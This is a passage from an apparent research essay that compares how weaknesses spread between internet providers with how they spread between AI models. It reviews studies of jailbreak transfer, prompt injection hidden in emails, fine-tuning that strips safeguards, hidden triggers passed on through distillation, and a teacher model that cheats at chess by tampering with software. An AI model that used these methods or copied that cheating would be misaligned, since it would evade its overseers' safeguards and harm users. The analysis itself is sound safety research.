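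In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010), Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues looked at where the infected computers were. They used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used, so practically everything arriving there was spam. Between 2005 and 2008 the trap recorded connections from about 138 million different internet addresses, which the researchers matched to 200 large providers in 40 countries.

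Ten providers accounted for about 30% of the addresses worldwide, and 50 accounted for more than half. The next 150 added only 8 percentage points. Estimates of the total number of internet providers ranged from 4,000 to 100,000, but solving the problem depended largely on the cooperation of a few dozen. These were mostly established businesses that a government could easily contact.

Internet providers with similar numbers of customers differed about a hundredfold in how many infected computers were on their networks. In the United States and Germany, providers under the same laws differed at least tenfold. Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that providers have a lot of freedom in how they deal with infections. One provider with over four million customers contacted roughly 1,000 of them a month about infections, though even a 1% infection rate would mean more than 40,000 customers with infected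 machines. Poor performance also persisted, as 34 providers were among the 50 with the most infected addresses in all four years.

Counting internet addresses is an imperfect way to count computers, because several computers can share one address and one computer can have many addresses over time. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated their analysis with daily counts and with the volume of spam. But they measured where the spam came from, not how much safer other people became when a provider improved. Some of their findings suggest that the gain could be short-lived. When certain providers stopped their customers' computers from sending email directly to the wider internet, the infected machines began sending it through the provider's own mail servers. In various cases, spam returned to its earlier volume within about a month.

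Concentration also varies with the type of crime. Van Eeten and colleagues point to "bulletproof" hosting, in which a company rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints. One willing host can be enough for that business, no matter how careful the fifty largest providers are.

### A filter that protects other people's networks

Every packet of data on the internet carries a source address, which the sender can forge. An attacker can send requests to many public servers with a victim's address as the source. The servers then send the victim their replies, which are larger than the requests, and the flood can knock the victim offline. A network can stop its own users from doing this by checking outgoing packets and dropping those with false addresses, a practice called source address validation.

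The network's operator pays for this filter, which protects other networks. A report by CAIDA, an internet research group, calls this a "tragedy of the commons" and adds that a badly configured filter can discard customers' legitimate traffic.

In *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks filter out packets with forged addresses, using software that volunteers install on their computers to try sending such packets. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks they tested did not filter them out. Filtering had been recommended for nearly 20 years, yet they found no measurable increase in its use over the previous decade.

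The same researchers tried to persuade operators to fix this. By December 2018 they had sent 1,877 private emails to networks that failed the test. The emails went out in bursts, but fixes did not surge after them or slow when they stopped. In April 2018 the researchers also began posting monthly lists of failing networks to public regional mailing lists for operators. Fixes then rose from 10.6 a month to 21.5. In Brazil, 21% of the networks that had failed the test fixed the problem in the year before the postings began there, and 31% did in the year after. In the United States the figure rose from 16% to 24%.

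There was no control group to confirm that public naming had caused this apparent success. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik, Luckie and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The team randomly assigned 2,320 operators in 118 countries, all of whose networks let forged packets out, to a control group or one of eight treatments. The treatments differed in who received the message (the operator, the national computer emergency team or a public mailing list) and in its wording. Some messages compared the operator with its peers, and others appealed to reciprocity.

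None of the treatments did significantly better than the control group. Some operators in every group fixed their networks, even in the control group, which received nothing, so the increase Luckie and colleagues saw may have had causes other than the notices. Lone and colleagues detected unfiltered networks indirectly and could have counted a device going offline as a fix, but this should affect all groups about equally. Their trial is therefore the better evidence on whether notices work.

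Public commitments to filter forged packets were no more effective than notices. Luckie and colleagues examined members of MANRS, a voluntary initiative on internet routing security, and most of these members had made such a commitment. In tests probably run by the members themselves, 11% of their networks let forged packets out. In tests probably run by visitors on ordinary connections, 25% did, compared with 22% of networks in general.

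Self-interest was not enough to get most networks to filter either. Luckie and colleagues also tested for a filter on incoming packets, which protects the network that installs it, and at least two-thirds of the networks tested lacked this filter too. Private notices did seem to encourage its use. Fixes fell to about one a month when the notices stopped, although there were only 87 such fixes in all. Operators surveyed by Lone and colleagues said they did not filter because they lacked time and technical expertise.

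Attaching a consequence to a message may matter more than how the message is worded. Lone and colleagues describe earlier research in which internet providers quarantined customers whose devices attackers could use against others. About 87% of those customers fixed the problem, even though it posed no risk to them and they could easily have left the quarantine without fixing it. Luckie and colleagues argue that manufacturers should turn on source address validation by default, which would remove the need to persuade thousands of operators one by one.

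### Disconnecting McColo

McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to customers including the operators of several large botnets. Complaints to the company achieved nothing. In November 2008 the *Washington Post* showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off. Clayton (2009) reports in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, so the infected computers kept running but received no instructions about what to send.

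After the shutdown, Google, which filtered email for businesses, saw spam fall by 70% (Google, 2009). Clayton confirmed a large drop in seven weeks of email records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Customers who relied on blacklists of known spam senders would have noticed less improvement than the overall drop. The blacklists had already been very good at catching these botnets' messages, and they caught a smaller share of the spam that remained.

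The improvement was also temporary. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reports that spam began to rise after two weeks and returned to its earlier volume in about four months. By January, Google had measured a 156% rise from the low point, which would put spam at about 77% of its old level. If the recovery was steady, the shutdown prevented roughly six weeks' worth of spam at the old volume.

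Two companies achieved that substantial benefit by dropping one customer, but the spammers learned from it. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggests that they may have been building sturdier botnets that each sent less spam, or holding back some capacity to avoid exposing another host. The next disconnection might therefore have achieved less.

### Fake bank websites and private lists

Phishing sites imitate a bank's website to collect customers' passwords. Banks hire specialist firms to get these sites removed, and each firm keeps its own list of the sites it has found. A firm may therefore know about a site that imitates a competitor's client and do nothing, while the competitor hired to remove such sites doesn't know it exists.

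Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton obtained two such firms' lists of phishing sites for *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008), which covers six months of data. They report in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, that sites stayed up about five days longer when the responsible firm never learned of them, and two days longer when it learned of them late. Moore told Harvard Magazine that the firm with the contract was unaware of more than a third of the pages imitating its clients.

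Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*, reports that phishing sites on free web hosting lasted 4.3 hours on average if the company they imitated knew about them and 114.7 hours if it didn't. A few long-lived sites raise the second average, but the median was also higher, at 29 hours compared with zero for the known sites.

Secrecy may not explain all of this gap. A site that is hard to find may also be hard to remove, or may attract so few visitors that nobody reports it. Moore and Clayton estimate that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk, but they based that figure on what they call a "rough and ready" model of visitors and losses, not on records of stolen money.

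Clayton's figures help explain why the firms kept their lists private. He estimated that over six months, sharing would have cut the exposure of one firm's banks from $276 million to $113 million, but that of the other firm's banks only from $32 million to $28.5 million. The second firm would have greatly improved its rival's product and received little in return. Eric Olson, a vice president at Cyveillance, a firm in this business, objected that if the best firms had to give away data they had paid to collect, they would leave the market. Moore and Clayton accept in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* that free riding is a concern, but doubt that it would drive out the best firms. Antivirus companies had been exchanging samples of malicious software since the early 1990s. The banks, which would gain most and were paying both firms, could also have made sharing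 a condition of their contracts.

Firms later shared data about Avalanche, a gang responsible for much of the phishing in 2009. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called this the most coordinated effort he had seen in five years, according to Computerwoche's *Report blames 'Avalanche' group for most phishing*. Fake sites came down much faster, but sharing was probably not the only reason, because the companies that register website names were also learning to recognise the gang's sites.

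### Reused passwords

When people use the same password on several websites, a theft from one site can give attackers access to accounts on another. Attackers automatically try the stolen email addresses and passwords on other sites. Suppose a hobby forum loses a million passwords, and 5% of its members have an account with the same password at an online shop. The attackers can then enter 50,000 of the shop's accounts, even though the shop has kept its own password records secure.

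The shop can protect itself by asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. But it then pays for the codes and loses some impatient customers because of the forum's mistake. Password reuse is the closest of these cases to attack transfer between AI models, although a reused password works as well at the shop as at the forum, while a jailbreak may work only some of the time on a different model.

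### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI has the features that made displacement possible in Mexico, and some of them are stronger. Refusals are visible protection, because anyone can ask a model for help and see whether it refuses. Switching is also easier. A car thief had to travel to another state and find each car separately, while someone refused by one AI service can open another in minutes, and any number of people can use the same model at once. Displacement could easily exceed 18% among people who already know about a permissive model and can run it.

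The Mexican thieves switched to other cars of the same models, though, and there was no clear evidence that they switched to different models. People misusing AI are likewise limited to AI models with the abilities they need. The thieves were also supplying an established trade in stolen parts, whereas an amateur who gets a refusal may give up. The 18% figure therefore can't be used as either an upper or a lower estimate for AI.

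Account monitoring is more like a hidden tracker. A user of a hosted model doesn't know which requests will lead the developer to investigate, and a criminal who makes many requests runs a growing risk, as the car gang did. If developers passed what they found to the police, criminals might become more cautious on every hosted service, including those with little monitoring. This benefit would not extend to private copies of open-weight models.

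The sources in AI are also concentrated, since only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. This makes it practical to negotiate with them or regulate them, as it did with the fifty internet providers. But reaching most of them helps less in AI. Cleaning up half of the infected computers reduces spam, while an attacker may need only one permissive model, as other criminals need only one bulletproof host.

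A more basic difference is that the attacker uses the weak product instead of attacking it. A driver without a tracker may lose the car, and a forum that leaks passwords may lose its members, so both have some reason to improve. The developer of a permissive model is more like the operator of a network without source address validation, and private notices and public pledges did little to change those operators' behavior. AI developers are far better known than most network operators, so public criticism may affect them more, but the trial by Lone and colleagues is a reason not to assume it will.

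The remedies also differ for hosted and open-weight models. A company that hosts a permissive model depends on other businesses for computing power and internet connections, which could drop it as McColo's suppliers did. McColo's case suggests that some customers would soon find another host, but even a few months' delay would help if defenders used it to prepare. A phishing site likewise stops collecting passwords when its host removes it. Neither remedy would affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

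## Controlled experiments on AI models

Studies of car theft and spam can only suggest how weaknesses spread between AI models. Researchers can test this more directly by trying the same attack on twenty models, or by training two copies of a model that differ in one way.

### Attacks that work on several models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the same jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models, or 380 pairs counting each direction of transfer separately. They also measured how similarly the models represent harmless requests internally. Similar models tended to share weaknesses, although some dissimilar pairs did too. In three further tests, they used distillation to make one model more like another, and jailbreaks that worked on the altered model then worked more often on the other.

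The distillation tests are stronger evidence than the comparison of pairs because the researchers themselves changed how similar the models were. Two models from the same company have similar training data, design and safety training, and any of these could explain a shared weakness.

An attacker learns little about breaking strong refusals by attacking a model with weak ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The attacks that worked best on other models included those found on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither of which is open-weight. Releasing a permissive model may therefore do little to help attackers find attacks that work on other models, unless it closely resembles a better-protected one.

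Transfer to commercial models is unreliable. Angell and colleagues describe transfer as inconsistent and unpredictable, especially when the target has had heavy safety training. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. The attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but on none of the closed models.

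Those 95 attacks can't be used to estimate a transfer rate, because the published set includes only attacks that failed to transfer. In the same competition, some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may make transfer look more common than it is. In the 2025 competition, attacks often transferred between models, including commercial ones, and the organisers warned that different companies' systems might fail together. Together, the two competitions suggest that a particular attack may well fail on another company's model, but a skilled person can often reuse the idea behind it.

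Angell and colleagues tested models without the filters that companies place around their hosted products. A transferred jailbreak has to get past these filters too. For example, if a jailbreak overcomes the second model's refusals 30% of the time and its filter 5% of the time, and the two are independent, it would overcome both 1.5% of the time. Angell and colleagues recommend relying more on such external safeguards, which a developer can check and update without retraining the model.

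### What distillation passes on

In distillation, a model called the student trains on answers from another model, called the teacher. If the teacher works through 50,000 programming problems, training on its answers adjusts the student's parameters so that it solves similar problems better. The student's developer doesn't need to see the teacher's parameters.

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers doesn't acquire the teacher's filters, account checks or monitoring, because these aren't part of the answers. The student can learn to imitate refusals, which are answers, but someone who asks the teacher only about programming will collect very few of them.

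Distillation may also make a student that already refuses harmful requests less likely to refuse them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. Even distillation intended to improve safety can have this effect. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained students on answers from a safer teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to help the students resist jailbreaks in several languages. The students became easier to jailbreak, although jailbreaks against the teacher had succeeded only 3.1% of the time.

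The researchers suggest that distillation may magnify small weaknesses in the teacher. But they also cite evidence that further training on harmless material can weaken refusals, so the students might have become less safe even with a perfect teacher. If the teacher's flaws are the cause, its developer can help by fixing them, but if any further training has this effect, only the student's developer can test for the damage and repair it.

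Distillation can improve some behaviours and worsen others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares a student of a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) with an ordinary model trained to follow instructions. In one test that tried to induce models to reveal private information, the student did so 50% of the time and the ordinary model 97%. But the student also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary model. A developer therefore can't assume that a student has its teacher's safeguards or has kept its own earlier ones.

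*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on even harmless answers from protected models can increase its harmful abilities, closing about 40% of the gap with an unrestricted leading model in the area of chemistry tested. Through distillation, a careful developer can therefore unwillingly contribute to someone else's less protected model, though experiments can't measure how much ability real distillation campaigns have transferred.

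### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A teacher model can pass some traits to a student model through data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an experiment on this effect and named it *subliminal learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they instructed a teacher to behave as if it had some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. The sequences never mentioned cats, but a student trained on them sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

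A toy model with two parameters, a and b, helps explain how this is possible. Suppose the strength of the model's preference for cats is a, and the numbers it produces depend on a + b. Both parameters start at 0. The teacher's training raises a to 1, so a + b also becomes 1. The student also starts with both parameters at 0 and trains only on the teacher's numbers, until its a + b is 1. Ordinary training changes both parameters equally, because they have the same effect on the numbers, so the student ends with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. It has acquired half the teacher's preference for cats without any data about cats.

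Now suppose the student is a different kind of model, whose numbers still depend on a + b but whose preference for cats is a − b. The same training again sets both a and b to 0.5, so the preference stays at zero. Real models have billions of parameters, but Cloud and colleagues' theory is similar. If teacher and student start with the same parameters, then under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves its parameters in the teacher's direction.

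Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that more complex traits can pass on in the same way:

- **Letter counting.** A student learned from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher.
- **A hidden trigger.** The researchers trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences did so 23.5% of the time, and never when the request contained a man's name or no name.
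- **Cheating at chess.** A teacher cheated in a game that it could win only by tampering with the software. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

These results worry safety researchers because someone inspecting the number sequences would find nothing about French or chess. If a careless developer's model had a hidden trigger, other developers who trained on its outputs might introduce the trigger into their own models, even after removing everything that looked suspicious.

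But Dubiński and colleagues present their results only as proof that such transfer can happen. For the chess result and the main French result, students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next words, which contain much more information than the words themselves. Someone copying a competitor's hosted model may see only the text. When a student had only the text, transferring the French trigger took a dataset 50 times larger, and the student answered in French at most 17% of the time.

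The effect is much weaker, or absent, when teacher and student come from different base models, which is a more important limit for transfer between companies. Dubiński and colleagues found that letter counting did not transfer from a Qwen teacher to Nvidia's Nemotron. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher had no special training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer of animal preferences in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from a different developer.

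In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between different models. They trained many small student models under varying settings and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among those students |
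|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increases are in percentage points of probability. They overstate the typical effect in the lower rows because they exclude students that showed no clear transfer. For Pythia and OLMo, chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students above every comparison student, so the 14% is probably a real effect. This effect is much smaller than the one within a single model, which could explain why experiments with fewer students found no effect.

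Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. But Tang and colleagues observed it in a small model when they trained all the parameters. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding but reports that the effect's strength varies with the trait, the task and the model. One model, Ministral, did not show the effect.

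Hidden traits are therefore more likely to spread among models built on the same open-weight model than between models that different companies train from scratch. The group sharing an open-weight model could still be large. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products are built on a few open models, a flaw in one model can cause related failures in all the products that use it. A fix spreads less reliably than the flaw because each company that built on the model has to choose to adopt it.

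### The gap between a model with and without safeguards

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough further training can undo the safeguards in any open-weight model. Developers can therefore only try to make this difficult enough that few people manage it. Two useful measurements are how much harmful ability the safeguards were holding back and how much effort it takes to restore it.

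Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate how much help a model gives with dangerous requests as

E = a × c

Here a is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to hazardous subjects, and c is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is E without safeguards minus E with them.

The team tested Meta's Llama 3 models on biology. With their safeguards intact, most of the models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. Without safeguards, they answered as many as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the safeguards had kept the models from using their knowledge but had not removed it. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for a model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for one with 405 billion. If removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both, the share of dangerous requests answered correctly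 would rise by about 50 percentage points for the small model (0.55 × 0.90) and 77 for the large one (0.85 × 0.90).

The gap also grew with size in Qwen 2.5, the other family the team tested. A developer that tests only the protected version would miss this growth, because E stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models with safeguards in place, whatever their size.

The questions have four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing, and if it answered every dangerous request, E would be 0.25. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The smallest Llama model's 55% may therefore reflect very little knowledge, in which case the real gap grows faster with size than the formula suggests. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that a model might know the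 answers to harmless test questions but give poor answers to dangerous ones, in which case E would overstate the danger.

A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean more people can exploit it. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so mainly well-resourced groups can tamper with them, at least until one of those groups shares its altered copy.

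Researchers have had difficulty comparing the durability of different models' safeguards because they used different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies it to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering. Without such a standard, a developer could call a safeguard durable after testing it only against a weak attack.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

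The safety gap compares a model with an altered copy of itself, so it doesn't measure marginal risk. OpenAI tried to estimate that risk before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker who had technical experts and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

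In biology, the training removed nearly all refusals and substantially improved scores on many tests. The altered copy still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on every internal test except one, where it scored one point higher. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the copy performed about as well as o3. The copy scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an already available open-weight model, when DeepSeek R1 could also search the web.

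In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general problems such as poor use of time. None of the models tested, including o3, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result is weak evidence of what an altered copy of a current model could do.

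OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered copies did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either area. In biology, a model at that level could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI also cited the small difference from existing open-weight models as a reason to proceed, an early example of using marginal risk to decide on a release.

Wallace and colleagues gave their own model, gpt-oss, specialised training but tested rival open-weight models largely as they were, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. Similar training would probably have improved the rivals' scores too, making gpt-oss's contribution look smaller. However, the researchers had limited specialist training data and used fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

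The comparison with o3 is less useful for estimating added risk. For the biology tests, OpenAI used an internal version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most an attacker might get from the public version. Outsiders had access only to the public version, which had safeguards. A downloadable model slightly less capable than the unrestricted o3 could therefore still give them capabilities they didn't have.

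OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, although SecureBio's involvement and the published limitations make the study more credible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against deliberate retraining before release. The public has less evidence about the worst case for other releases, and no reason to assume that test results for them would be equally reassuring.

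### Filtering the training data

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, current methods of making safety training resist tampering can be undone within minutes. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent a model from acquiring hazardous knowledge.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on all the data. For the others, they removed documents that might teach the model about biological threats. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. They also tried using a second program to check some of the flagged documents and keep those that weren't really about a hazardous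 subject. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about biological threats, but about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best existing safeguards added after training could withstand. They also kept their resistance after further training on harmless encyclopedia articles, which quickly ruined one of those existing safeguards. The second result matters for ordinary users, who may adapt a model for their own work without intending to make it less safe.

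The ten thousand steps of retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. That is a serious obstacle for a casual user, though a small expense for the kind of attacker OpenAI had in mind. O'Brien and colleagues did not show what would happen with a hundred times as much effort.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The researchers gave the models 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models answered well. Adding another safeguard after training reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the team tried. A model may add little for someone who can already find the right passage. It could add more by searching thousands of papers and combining what it finds, but the tests did not measure this.

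OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of certain biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Once both models had stopped refusing requests, they performed about equally well on biology. The remaining half of the data may have been enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove almost all such material. The two studies also used models of very different size and ability, so they can't settle how well thorough filtering would work on a leading model.

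Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or technical field. It works less well against general tendencies, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests, because a model can learn these with a little further training. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because finding a flaw to repair it requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. Filtering could therefore reduce the spillover from an open-weight release in some parts of biology while doing little about cyberattacks.

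A model trained without hazardous knowledge can still use that knowledge when someone supplies it, and a company that hosts its model could benefit from this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting such a model to a specialist database only for trusted users. Everyone else would get a model that does not know the material, which is safer than one that knows it and usually refuses to share it.

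### From test scores to real harm

These experiments measured whether a model would answer a request and how good its answers were, often using harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They did not measure harm. Besides information, someone planning a biological attack needs materials, practical skill and time, and has to avoid being caught. A better answer could matter a great deal if a missing explanation was the only obstacle, but it may change nothing if the planner would have failed anyway for lack of laboratory skill.

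The number of successful attacks also depends on how many people attempt one. If access to a permissive model raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 20%, it adds 100 successful attacks when 1,000 people try, but only one when 10 people do. Laboratory tests can help estimate the two success rates but not the number of attempts, which the release of a permissive model might increase.

Experiments also leave out the attacker's choice of tool, because a researcher assigns a model and keeps working on it. Competitions are a little more realistic because participants choose their own attacks, but prizes attract people whose aims and skills differ from criminals'. Dziemian and colleagues also gave participants more information about the target than a real attacker would usually have. They treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single attempt, not as an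 estimate of how often attacks happen.

Tests can also understate how dangerous a model is. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluation may miss a dangerous ability. An attacker may also think of an approach the researchers did not try. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

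## Observed copying: large-scale distillation of protected models

In laboratory studies of distillation, researchers choose the teacher and student models. During 2026, US companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling commercial models without permission, on a much larger scale than in those studies. Companies can see the requests sent to models they host, so the accusations included detailed figures. But the accusers are competitors or a rival government, and the figures measure how much data the developers collected rather than how much their models learned from it.

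### The disclosures of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of training their models on answers from its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used services that resell access to it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. In the same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

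In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Chen and Zhang (2026) asked Alibaba for comment for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* but had received none when they published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress.

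The following month, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of building its new model, Kimi K3, with outputs from Claude Fable 5, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

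In September, three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI) issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the allegations were groundless and that developers everywhere, including in the United States, use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

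The next day Anthropic published a threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describing campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. Two of them, SenseTime and the phone maker Xiaomi, were not among the six developers the agencies had named. The table compares the report's counts with the February ones. The daily averages for May to July are based on 92 days.

| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September | Average per day |
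|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

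The September counts add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total. Some of this increase may come from better detection.

On 12 October, Anthropic announced new defences for the reasoning that Claude writes out before its answer, which is particularly useful for training another model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the defences had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and reported a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

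### How reliable the accusations are

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February post it also used the campaigns to argue for US export controls on chips. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its counts. But it is best placed to know who uses Claude. It says that it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, that other details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services.

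The replies from China have mostly avoided these details. The Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, but its main argument was that distillation is normal, which could be true even if the campaigns happened. That argument has some support. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites Elon Musk's courtroom testimony that his company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent and that AI companies generally distil each other's models. Sokhansanj also argues that distillation isn't theft, because it copies no code or parameters and AI outputs generally have no copyright. He considers the use of false accounts to get around a ban a better target for legal action. Whether the copying was legal doesn't change how dangerous a copied ability is.

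The joint advisory is less reliable on details, and one of its claims can't be right as written. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled twelve US models to train R1 and V3. But according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, OpenAI released one of the twelve, GPT-5, in August 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that same month and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could hardly have collected answers from these models before their release. R1 first came out in January 2025, before most of the twelve.

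The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, or they may have combined lists from different periods. The error makes the advisory weak evidence about which model's outputs went into which product, but it doesn't clear DeepSeek, which Anthropic and OpenAI each accused separately. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, so it mixes copying of protected models with use of a public one.

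Large-scale collection of Claude's answers very probably took place, because Anthropic's account is specific and the accused companies have not answered it in detail. How much those companies gained is much less certain.

### What the exchange counts leave out

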